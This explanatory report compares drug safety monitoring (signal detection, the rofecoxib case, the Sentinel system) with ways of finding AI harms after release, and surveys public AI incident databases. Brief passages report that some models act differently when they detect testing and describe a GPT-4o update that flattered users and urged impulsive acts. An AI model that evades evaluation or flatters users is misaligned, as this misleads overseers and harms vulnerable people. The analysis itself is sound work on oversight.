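# Finding dangerous uses of AI after release: what drug safety monitoring, incident reports, bug bounties and usage monitoring can catch, and how fast

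## Why are some dangerous uses of AI found only after release?

A society can control a dangerous product before or after its release. Approval before release means a company may not sell a product, or open it to users, until someone has judged it safe enough. Discovery after release means finding a harmful use or effect from what happens once people have the product. Drug regulators do both. They review trials before a drug goes on sale, collect reports of harm for as long as people take it, and sometimes withdraw a drug they had approved.

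AI companies test a model before release by giving it sets of prepared questions and by having people attack it, a practice known as red-teaming. Some harmful uses are still found only after release, mainly because nobody thought of them during testing.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug when its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions on the label, according to *E2E Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2005), its guide to monitoring drugs after approval. Doctors and patients soon depart from those conditions. The agency warns that in the first months on the market, a drug may be used in settings that the trials did not cover and by a much larger population.

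A general-purpose AI model has no comparable label. Its maker trains it to perform a wide range of tasks, and users decide which ones. This makes it hard to follow risk management standards, which first ask an organisation to write down its system's intended use and foreseeable misuses. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on the wording of a request and on the tools and software around it. They also found that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Better lists would help, but they would not cover every danger. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) give the example of two AI systems whose interaction has consequences that neither maker could have tested for alone.

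People can come to use an AI product in ways its maker did not plan, as happened with ChatGPT. In May 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that people had come to rely on the chatbot for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus (quoted in Willison 2025). By that November around 10% of chats seemed to concern emotions, according to a Washington Post analysis cited in Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025). Seeking advice is not in itself harmful, but a company that had tested its model on coding, homework and chemical weapons would have learned little about how it responds to a person in distress.

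Drug regulators have long faced a milder form of this problem. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI while it is in use, recommends their approach because after approval they monitor "the deployed system as actually used".

### What a clean test can rule out

Testers may miss a rare danger even when they are looking for it. Statisticians have a simple formula for estimating how common a problem could still be when a test finds no sign of it.

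If a drug causes a serious reaction in a fraction p of patients, the chance that none of n patients has one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n. By this "rule of three", if none of n patients has a reaction, rates of up to 3/n remain possible at 95% confidence. After a trial of 3,000 patients with no reactions, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million later users. The true rate could also be zero, and the trial's result is consistent with both.

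Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) put the same point more memorably in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*. If none of n patients had the reaction, three of the next n quite possibly will.

The formula can also be used to work out how large a trial a regulator would need. In *Rare adverse events in clinical trials*, Onakpoya (2017) calculates that a trial needs 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000. For a reaction that affects 1 in 100,000, it would need 300,000 patients, far more than most trials have. These numbers assume that the reaction never happens without the drug. Some older patients will have heart attacks anyway, so a heart attack in a trial of older patients is little evidence that the drug caused it, and trials need to be even larger to detect reactions that are also common illnesses.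 RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, quotes an international guideline under which trials before approval are "not expected to characterize rare adverse events", such as those that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

The limits of small tests matter more for AI because it is used so heavily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of requests, while the largest models answer billions a day. If 3,000 test requests produce no harmful answers, the upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence, is still about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service with a billion requests a day would produce a million harmful answers daily.

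Jones and colleagues found a partial way around this. They sent the model each request many times and estimated the chance that any one answer would be harmful. A request that draws a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries looks safe in a single test but is not safe at scale. The highest of these chances rose in a regular pattern as the number of requests grew, so the researchers fitted a line through the ten highest and extended it. Using 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse forecasts. Such a forecast is far more useful to a company deciding whether to launch than a test that finds no harmful answers.

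However, their method and the rule of three both assume that the test requests are a fair sample of what users will later ask. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that data from a small early release would only partly fix a mismatch, since what people ask changes over time.

Let s be the share of real use that the tests left out, h the rate of harm within that share, and r the rate of harm in everything else. The overall rate of harm is (1 − s) × r + s × h. A test that finds no harm puts an upper limit on r but not on s × h. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of conversations were of a kind nobody tested, and 1 in 100 of those went badly. The untested use alone would then produce harm in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and a million clean test requests on other subjects would not reveal it. More testing of the same kind does not solve the problem, mainly because a larger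 sample helps find rare failures in the uses it covers but not in the uses it leaves out.

The assumption also fails when only the wording of a request changes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used a model to write 25 new versions of harmful requests with the same meaning, and found that the estimated rates of harmful answers shifted with the wording. A result for one phrasing is therefore weak evidence about another. Estimates over many requests could predict the risk of unseen ones quite accurately, but this again helps when the unseen requests resemble the tested ones, and those of deliberate misusers may not. The simulated attackers in the forecasting study did not adapt to the model's answers, whereas a real attacker can try something else after a refusal.

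Some models can now detect when they are being tested and behave differently than they do in use, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the expert review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.

Some harms take longer to appear than any test lasts. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI over its whole life, lists emotional dependency and the loss of skills among the harms that can be observed only through continuous monitoring. It also warns that averages can mislead, since a jump in session length may reflect healthy interest among adults but dependency among adolescents. The proposal supports these points with design arguments rather than measurements, but medical reviewers already have a similar concern. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling trial results,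 advises readers who see a claim of "zero events" to check how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

### Three delays

If some harmful uses are bound to surface after release, the practical question is how quickly. The answer has three parts.

| Delay | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | First harmful use | Someone able to act recognises it |
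| Response delay | Recognition | A measure stops or reduces the harm |
| Disclosure delay | Recognition | Outsiders learn of it |

A company can fix a fault quietly and publish an account months later, or warn the public before it has a remedy. The harm done before a remedy arrives depends roughly on the number of harmful uses a day multiplied by the number of days taken to find and fix the fault. Delayed disclosure also matters, because other companies may have the same fault in their products and users cannot guard against a danger they have not heard of.

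The table measures the time until someone able to act learns of the harm. A user who notices that a chatbot is encouraging a friend's delusions cannot change the chatbot, so the time their complaint sits unread in a support inbox counts toward the delay.

Public health officials already time outbreak detection and response in a similar way. Their "7-1-7" target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven more to complete a set of early responses. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The median times were six days to detect an event, zero to notify the authorities and eight to complete the early responses. But only 11 of the 41 events met all three targets, and the slowest detection took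 157 days. The countries chose which events to include, so the results are not from a random sample.

Two details also apply to AI. First, Bochner and colleagues count an event as detected once anyone has recorded it in any system, which happens before someone able to act recognizes it. The detection delay in the table is therefore closer to their detection and notification times combined. Second, the most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease, and people often see the first case of a new harm without recognizing it.

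It can be harder to decide when a delay in detection began than when it ended, because more than one starting point may be fair. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Detecting the faulty update and starting to respond took about three days from its launch. But people had begun to bring personal troubles to the chatbot many months earlier, and the delay is that long if it is measured from the start of this new use, which OpenAI had not designed the chatbot around.

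### Waiting for reports or searching for harm

How long it takes to detect harm depends heavily on whether anyone is looking for it. Spontaneous reporting relies on doctors, users or companies to send in reports, while active surveillance means searching records for harm without waiting for a report.

For drugs, a spontaneous report is typically a message from a doctor or patient to the manufacturer or regulator about a suspected reaction. Reporting takes few resources, and the person reporting doesn't need to know what the regulator expected to find. Reports can therefore reveal a pattern that suggests a new harm and calls for investigation, called a signal. The FDA's guidance on interpreting such evidence, *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment*, accepts that a single well-documented case can count as a signal, particularly when the event almost never happens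 without the drug.

Reports are a poor measure of how common a harm is. Many people never report, and a count of harms gives no rate without the number of people exposed, which the FDA can only estimate. The number of reports also rises and falls with media attention and the time since launch, so a hundred reports may mean that a drug is dangerous or only that it is well publicised. The FDA also cautions that the absence of a signal does not mean the absence of a problem.

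Active surveillance tries to count every case in a defined group. Investigators may review medical records at chosen hospitals, or use prescription data to find everyone who received a drug and then send their doctors a questionnaire. Because they know the size of the group, they can calculate how often a harm occurs. But active surveillance costs more, the hospitals may not be typical, and doctors may not reply.

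Unlike drug makers, an AI company can often monitor use directly, because it passes through the company's computers. The company can run a classifier, a program that labels each conversation as harmful or harmless, over millions of records. But someone must first decide what the classifier should look for. For a time, OpenAI did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Active surveillance for a harm that nobody has identified usually starts only after a complaint or a chance observation. It can then establish the scale of the harm far faster than further complaints would.

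### Who holds the information

Both methods need information that no single party has in full. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides this information into three kinds.

Model integration and usage information covers which applications and industries use a model, and how heavily. The model's host, the company whose servers run it, usually has this information. The host may be the developer or another company. For example, Microsoft hosts Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral developed.

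Application usage information covers what people do with a product, such as screening job applicants or seeking therapy. The application's developer holds most of it. Duolingo, for example, receives the data from users of its language-learning product built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The company hosting the model also processes that data, but its customers expect it not to look closely. OpenAI fills all of these roles for ChatGPT, so it sees much more there than when another business builds on its models. If people run a downloaded model on their own machines, there may be no company that can see how they use it.

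Impact and incident information covers how AI affects people and society. It includes incidents, in which an AI system contributed to harm, and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. It also includes slower effects, such as those on employment. Much of this happens offline, so Stein and colleagues expect outside sources, such as incident reports, surveys of affected people and economic statistics, to provide this information better than company records do.

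As Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho point out in Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), most information about how AI systems perform after release is privately held. Stein and colleagues want governments to request more of it, but acknowledge the drawbacks. A company that must publish how many accounts it closed for misuse has a reason to detect less misuse. Users who agree to share their chats may write differently because they know others will read them. A regulator can avoid some of these problems by running the reporting channel itself, as drug regulators do, so that reports need not pass through the company they concern.

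The three kinds of information are valuable when combined, and the current division between them does the most harm by making this harder. A psychiatrist who admits three patients with similar delusions after weeks of conversation with a chatbot can't tell whether they come from a thousand such users or ten million. The chatbot's maker knows the number of users but may never hear about the patients.

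## How do drug regulators find harms after approval, and how long does it take?

Drug regulators face the psychiatrist's problem every day. Over decades, they have built ways to pool doctors' scattered observations and compare them with the health records of millions of people. The history of withdrawn drugs shows how long it takes for someone to suspect a harm, and how long it then takes to act on that suspicion.

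### From a doctor's report to a decision

The antibiotic telithromycin went on sale in the United States in April 2004 with a label that did not mention severe liver injury. If a patient's liver failed, the doctor had to suspect the drug and report it before anyone else could learn of the case. According to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on what AI in healthcare can learn from drug safety, such a report describes the patient, the reaction and its treatment, gives the drug's name, dose and dates, and notes any other medicines the patient was taking.

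The report then joins millions of others in a database. Procedures differ between agencies, but *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (Norén, Donegan and colleagues, 2025) describes four common steps. The first is detection, in which reviewers read incoming reports and run statistical checks across a wide range of drugs and reactions, because they cannot know in advance what they are looking for. Second, an expert validates the signal by checking whether the label already lists the reaction, whether two reports describe the same patient, and whether the patients' own illnesses explain the reaction better than the drug does. This step is meant to be quick. Third, the agency prioritizes signals that involve severe reactions or widely used drugs. Fourth, specialists carry out a full assessment, gathering trials, published papers and health records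 to judge whether the drug is the cause.

In the European Union, a designated member country or a member of the safety committee must confirm a signal before the committee takes it up, according to *Signal management and risk minimization strategy*. The committee may then do nothing, ask for more information or recommend action.

Regulators withdraw a drug only as a last resort. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) lists the milder measures: a regulator can add the adverse reaction to the label, add a warning, name groups of patients who should not take the drug, or make the company write to doctors. It can also suspend or revoke the licence, and companies sometimes withdraw a drug before a regulator forces them to.

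In January 2006, doctors published three case reports of severe liver injury in patients taking telithromycin. The FDA issued public advice the same month, 21 months after the drug's launch. It then studied the link and strengthened the warning on the label in June (Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues, 2015, *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*).

### The proportional reporting ratio

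Between telithromycin's launch and March 2007, the FDA's database gained about 3.5 million reports, and 28 of them linked the drug to severe liver injury. Reviewers need a way to find such small clusters. Evans, Waller and Davis developed a simple method using British reports in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001). The method compares the share of a drug's reports that concern one reaction with the same share for all other drugs.

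| | Reaction of interest | All other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | a = 20 | b = 980 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 199,000 |

The formula is:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

In this invented example, the reaction appears in 20 of the drug's 1,000 reports (2%) and in 1,000 of the 200,000 reports for all other drugs (0.5%), so the ratio is 4.

Evans and colleagues treated a result as a signal if there were at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if drug and reaction had nothing to do with each other. With N for the total number of reports, it is:

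χ² = N(ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here it comes to about 44, so the example easily passes all three tests. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a draft for the EU's own database, uses nearly identical thresholds. As an alternative, it allows a test that requires the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval to be at least 1. In the example, the interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.2. The agency describes the thresholds as empirical and says that no gold standard exists. Lowering them would catch more real harms but also produce more false alarms.

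A ratio of 4 means that the reaction takes up four times its usual share of the drug's reports, not that the drug makes the reaction four times as likely. A heart drug, for example, will attract reports of heart attacks because its users already have heart disease. When Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 new drugs with many reports, it produced 481 signals. About 70% were reactions that doctors already knew of, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further investigation. A team of experts can manage that many, and the method's main purpose is to narrow the reports to a manageable number.

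The ratio's great advantage is that regulators can calculate it without knowing how many people take the drug. But it also depends on the reports about other drugs in the database. Suppose a scandal over another medicine brings in 3,000 extra reports of the same reaction. The share for all other drugs rises to 4,000 in 203,000, or just under 2%, and the ratio for the first drug falls from 4 to about 1. The signal disappears although nothing about the first drug has changed, an effect the European Medicines Agency calls masking.

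### Missing and late reports

*Why are there deadly drugs?* (Lexchin, 2015) cites a review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies from 12 countries, which found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. At that rate, the 20 reports in the example would represent more than 300 patients.

Even severe reactions can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis destroys large areas of skin and can kill, so it is hard for a doctor to overlook. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) says that Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of the country's 674 cases over six years. The paper also cites a review of 50 studies on why doctors do not report reactions. Usually, they did not know the rules, were reluctant to report a mere suspicion, or procrastinated.

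If doctors failed to report 94% of every kind of reaction, the PRR would stay the same, since all four numbers would shrink by the same factor. The signal would just take longer to reach three reports. In practice, underreporting is uneven. Doctors are least likely to report a reaction they don't connect with the drug, which lowers the count a but barely changes b. The method therefore works worst for unexpected reactions, which it is most needed to find.

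Hashiguchi and colleagues studied how late reports affect signal detection. They took six drug-reaction pairs from the FDA's database, three in which the label had listed the reaction from the start and three in which it had not. Using the PRR and two similar measures, they checked every three months whether a signal had appeared. Signals appeared within 2 to 10 months of launch for the listed reactions, but took 18 to 44 months for the unlisted ones. Median times from the patient falling ill to the report arriving ranged from 99 to 126 days for listed reactions and from 173 to 328 days for unlisted ones. After the FDA issued public advice, the medians for unlisted reactions fell to between 16 and 87 days.

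The researchers then recalculated the results as if every slow report had arrived 15 days after the reaction. The signal for telithromycin would have come after 9 to 11 months instead of 18 to 23. For exenatide, a diabetes drug linked to inflammation of the pancreas, it would have come within 5 months instead of 33 to 44.

These gains are probably too optimistic. Doctors and companies sent in 284 of the 328 exenatide reports from late 2007 on, when the FDA was publicising the danger. Moving those reports earlier assumes that doctors would have suspected the drug before the warnings. The 15-day rule also counts from when a company learns of a case, which can be months after the patient falls ill. And the six pairs were not a random sample, since all had drawn heavy media coverage.

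Statistics are not always the fastest way to find a harm. The FDA issued its first advice on exenatide in October 2007, but none of the three measures produced a signal until 2008. People reading individual reports can act on a few convincing cases before the totals look unusual.

### From first report to withdrawal

A signal does little for patients until someone acts on it. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) is the broadest attempt to time both the first report of a harm and the withdrawal that followed. It covers prescription products that regulators or companies had withdrawn over suspected harm since 1950, identified from World Health Organization (WHO) lists, regulators' websites, textbooks and medical journals. It excludes products withdrawn for purely commercial reasons. For each product, it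 records the years of launch, the first published report of the reaction, and the first withdrawal in any country.

| Median interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The first two rows do not add up to the third because each row is a separate median. The first report came within about a year for a quarter of the products launched after 1960, and after ten years or more for another quarter.

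The more recently a drug was launched, the sooner the first report of harm came. The researchers credit better monitoring and reporting, and suggest that new drugs may now reach more people faster. But among drugs launched after 1960, the time from first report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten, and drugs with a quick first report did not leave the market any faster after it. However, more than 80% of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half of all the withdrawals studied.

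These trends are biased, because a drug launched in 2005 could be in the study only if it had been withdrawn by 2014. All the recent drugs on the list therefore have short histories, which exaggerates the improvement in detection. The bias should also have made responses look faster, so their lack of steady improvement is worse than it first appears.

Part of the delay comes from weak evidence. For 71% of the products, the best evidence available before withdrawal was case reports, which rarely prove that the drug caused the harm. Randomised trials were the best evidence for about 6%, and systematic reviews for about 1%. The share that relied on case reports fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the last group had only 26 products. Suspected reactions often get no formal study. Onakpoya and colleagues (2015) cite a survey of 63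 suspected reactions described in medical journals in 1997, of which 52 received no further detailed study.

The study cannot settle whether regulators should act sooner, because it includes only drugs that were eventually withdrawn. It leaves out every drug that came under suspicion, stayed on sale and turned out to be safe. A regulator that acted on every first report would often withdraw useful drugs, which also harms patients. Delays are harder to defend when patients have died. Of 81 drugs launched after 1950 and later withdrawn over deaths, 47% stayed on sale for more than two years after the first reported death. Onakpoya and colleagues recommend considering temporary suspensions in such cases, which do less harm than withdrawals if the suspicion proves wrong.

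Countries also reached different decisions about the same drugs. Only 9% of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, and 39% were withdrawn in one country. The first recorded death linked to metamizole, a painkiller, was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, but Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999.

### Rofecoxib and the problem of common illnesses

The best-known failure of drug monitoring involved rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in May 1999. In Merck's VIGOR trial, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. The FDA received the results in June 2000. About 0.5% of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia,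 Schuemie and colleagues, 2018).

The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a history of this family of drugs, recounts that the investigators favoured the second explanation. To explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent four in every five heart attacks, a remarkable effect for a painkiller.

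The FDA wanted to add a warning about heart risks to the label, but the industry objected and the negotiations took more than a year, according to Lexchin. The new text appeared in April 2002, in the less prominent "precautions" section, and described the clinical significance of the finding as unknown. In September 2004 another trial, APPROVe, found more heart attacks and strokes with rofecoxib than with a placebo after 18 months of use. Because the comparison was with a placebo, a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the difference. Merck withdrew the drug the same month.

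By then more than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) report that APPROVe found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. Applied to 80 million users, that rate gives about 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. This rough figure may well be too high, because it applies the risk found in the trial's patients, who took rofecoxib for a long time, to everyone who took the drug. The researchers' own data from Britain showed a higher risk only after three months of continuous use.

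Doctors' reports did not reveal harm on this scale because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so each one seemed to need no special explanation. If 2% of such patients normally have a heart attack each year, a doctor with 50 of them expects one heart attack a year. A drug that raises the risk by half would increase that to three every two years, and nobody could notice that difference from a single practice. It becomes visible only when someone compares the rate among thousands of people who take the drug with the rate among similar people who do not.

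Patadia and colleagues tested this by looking back at when the danger would have shown up in two sets of data: the WHO's international database of case reports and the health records of 30 million people in four European countries. In the health records, heart attacks were already 4.5 times as frequent during rofecoxib use as without it by the third quarter of 2000. In the case reports, the first suspected heart attack appeared only in late 2003, and the signal crossed its threshold in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. The WHO database eventually held 2,422 such reports. In 93% of them, the heart attack had happened before the withdrawal, but doctors, patients and companies reported it only after the danger became public.

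Other researchers have found early signs of harm in other data. *The Tell-Tale Heart*, a study of two Boston hospitals, found that heart attack admissions had risen well above their usual level eight months after rofecoxib's launch, and returned to that level within a month of the drug's withdrawal. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British doctors' records to compare each patient's rofecoxib use just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier months, which cancels out lasting differences between patients. They also compared patients who had such an event with similar patients who had not.

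| Evidence | Earliest sign of harm | Time since launch in May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Boston hospital admissions | January 2000 | 8 months |
| VIGOR trial | June 2000 | 13 months |
| European health records | Third quarter of 2000 | 14–16 months |
| British records, each patient compared with earlier months | Within 2 years | 2 years |
| British records, patients compared with similar patients | Within 3 years | 3 years |
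| WHO case reports | Fourth quarter of 2004 | Over 5 years |

Except for the trial and the case reports, every result in the table was found in hindsight, by researchers who knew which drug and which illness to look at. A regulator in 2000 would have had thousands of combinations to check. Patadia and colleagues did not adjust for other differences between users and non-users, and they add that access to fresh records could take up to a year. Their search terms for the case reports include "acute myocardial infarction" but not "myocardial infarction" alone, so they may have missed some earlier reports. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* notes that the FDA was already reviewing reports of heart problems in February 2001. The health records therefore probably led the case reports by less than four years.

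Even so, the longest delay came after the first strong evidence. Merck and the FDA had the VIGOR result 13 months after launch, but rofecoxib stayed on sale for another four years and three months. Health records might have shortened that delay, mainly because researchers could have used them to test the naproxen theory by comparing rofecoxib users with people who took neither drug.

### Sentinel

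The rofecoxib affair pushed regulators towards active surveillance. The FDA began work on a national system, Sentinel, in 2008, tested a smaller version from 2009 and launched the full system in 2016. By then it covered the medical and pharmacy records of 178 million members of health plans.

Gavin, Sundermann and Wieland, who work for health data and clinical research companies, describe Sentinel's design in *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management* (2025). Each organisation keeps its own patients' records and converts them to a common format. When the FDA has a question, every organisation runs the same query on its own computers, so the FDA can study very large numbers of patients without holding their files. The EU's counterpart, DARWIN EU, works in the same way.

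Little has been published on how fast this is. Norén and colleagues describe Sentinel's studies as "rapid-cycle" but give no typical turnaround time, and say studies of cause and effect often need more time than regulators normally allow. They also cite a survey of drug companies in which half wanted such analyses within two weeks, and 8 of 18 named the time needed to run them as a problem.

Sentinel also has not yet shown that it can find harms nobody suspected. The FDA recently used it to search for unknown side effects of three drugs, including semaglutide, the ingredient in a popular weight-loss injection. The statistical alerts matched what doctors already knew, and the FDA classed none as a new signal. This is mildly reassuring about the drugs, but it does not show how well Sentinel would detect a hidden danger. A British pilot study produced around 500 statistical signals from doctors'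 records. Reviewers dismissed more than 400 of them at the validation stage, and the study found no new side effects.

Only 2.9% of more than 2,400 drug safety signals from 1986 to 2019 came from analyzing health records and similar population data. Most of that period predates the full Sentinel system, so the figure is weak evidence of what Sentinel could do now. But it shows how heavily drug regulators have relied on individual reports.

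Health records have been more useful for checking suspicions that came from elsewhere. After receiving reports of abnormal uterine bleeding in women on blood thinners, the FDA used health records to confirm that severe bleeding was more common in these women than in women not taking the drugs, and added the risk to the labels. Reports from Israel and the United States likewise gave the first sign that some Covid-19 vaccines could cause inflammation of the heart in young men. American researchers could quickly estimate how often this happened because they had several large sets of records and a study design ready before the first report arrived.

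### How far the comparison with AI holds

Balendran and colleagues propose a similar system for AI in healthcare, which they call "algorithmovigilance", a term Embi coined in 2021. Patients, doctors and hospitals would report harmful errors, and developers would publish the known ones, much as a drug's leaflet lists side effects. Each report would record the software version and the events that led to the error.

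The cause of a harm is easier to prove with AI than with drugs. To test whether a drug is responsible, a doctor can stop it and later give it again, which may injure the patient a second time. An engineer can rerun the same input on a copy of the AI system without endangering anyone, and can remove one component at a time to find the fault. A chatbot's answers vary, so the engineer may need many runs. Months of conversation that slowly changed how someone thinks are much harder to rerun, because the person's replies were part of the cause.

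Drugs are easier to monitor in other ways. A drug comes in a known dose, so Moslemzadeh and colleagues could sort patients by milligrams a day and months of use. Chatbot use has no equivalent unit. A chatbot's maker can count hours and messages, but an hour of homework help is a very different exposure from an hour spent on a user's delusion. Regulators can also use sales and prescriptions to estimate how many people take a drug, whereas an AI product's maker holds most of the comparable figures.

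A drug's composition is also stable. The rofecoxib on sale in 2004 was the same substance as in 1999, so five years of evidence concerned one product. An AI company can change its model at any time, so reports from a single year may describe several different systems. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, far too soon for a method that needs 18 months to produce a signal. Slow methods can still catch harms that persist from one version to the next. When a company finds a fault, it can replace the model for all its users at once, without the physical recall a drug would require.

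The PRR would also be harder to use for chatbots. Drug databases contain thousands of very different substances, so each drug can be compared with many that are unlike it. The leading chatbots are few and work in similar ways. If all of them led to the same kind of harm equally often, each would have a ratio of about 1 and none would stand out.

The comparison between drugs and AI is weakest for deliberate misuse, which Balendran and colleagues do not discuss as a difference between the two. A drug's side effects do not change to avoid detection, and patients usually want their doctors to find them. But someone who uses AI for fraud will not report it, the victim may not know that AI was involved, and the fraudster can change methods after a company blocks the first one. A fall in reports could therefore mean either less fraud or better concealment.

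Drug regulators have some experience of harms that depend on how people choose to use a product. Abuse and dependence contributed to 52 of the 462 withdrawals. In the 2015 study of drugs withdrawn over deaths, withdrawal came an average of 13 years after the first reported death when the deaths were from overdoses, compared with 4 years when patients had died at normal doses. The overdose group had only 12 drugs, so these averages are uncertain. A slower response to overdoses is understandable, because a regulator can blame the user and leave the product on sale.

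But many AI harms happen without the company or the user intending them, as when a chatbot worsens a vulnerable person's state of mind. The user's family may be eager to report such a harm. The comparison with drugs works well for these cases. Depression and anxiety are common, so a psychiatrist could not notice a modest rise caused by chatbots, just as a family doctor could not notice the extra heart attacks caused by rofecoxib. Case reports might reveal a rare and striking pattern of delusions, but measuring a rise in depression would require comparing heavy users with similar people who use chatbots little or not at all.

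Sentinel's design offers a partial model for doing this. AI companies could run an agreed query on their own records and share only the results. This would show how many people were exposed, but the companies do not hold their users' medical records, so someone would have to link the two sets of data. Gavin and colleagues describe methods that match records through coded identifiers instead of names. In medicine, both sets of records come from organisations that are used to sharing health data for research. An AI company would need its users' trust, and probably their consent, before it connected their conversations to their diagnoses.

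Drug regulators have made the least progress in shortening the time between a report and a response, and better data alone would not shorten it. One proposal from medical AI is to decide on the response in advance. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends that developers write a monitoring plan before launch, with alert thresholds, the names of those responsible, and the conditions under which developers will return to an earlier version or retire the system. The negotiations over rofecoxib's label might have been shorter if Merck and the FDA had agreed beforehand how many extra heart attacks would be too many.

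## What do public databases of AI incidents catch?

Drug regulators rely on reports from doctors and companies. Most countries have no similar reporting system for AI, and the few laws that require reporting are narrow. A handful of public databases come closest to a common record of AI incidents, and they draw mostly on the news.

### Three databases

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, opened to the public in November 2020. Contributors send in news articles, court filings and social media posts, and human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or adds to an existing entry. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these people submit articles they happen to come across, so coverage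 depends on what a small group reads.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires each entry to have a specific event and an alleged harm that would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The editors do not rule on whether the allegation is true. Near misses also qualify, but only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, an attempted voice-cloning fraud qualifies if a bank clerk stops the customer from paying, but a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not.

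The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, automates nearly all of this work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the system. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, then label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes the summaries and looks for duplicates. About 1,000 AI-related events a day yield 10 to 30 entries.

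A "hazard" is anything that could plausibly lead to an incident, which is a much looser test than requiring a near miss. In early December 2026, the hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction and a talk the Greek prime minister gave students about deepfakes.

The third database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It is now open to the public and accepts submissions, although AIAAIC reserves its data on impacts for premium members. It has the widest scope of the three because it also covers controversies. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) drew 202 privacy and ethics incidents from the database and sorted them by type and contributing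 factors.

| Database | Who selects entries | What it includes besides actual harm | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
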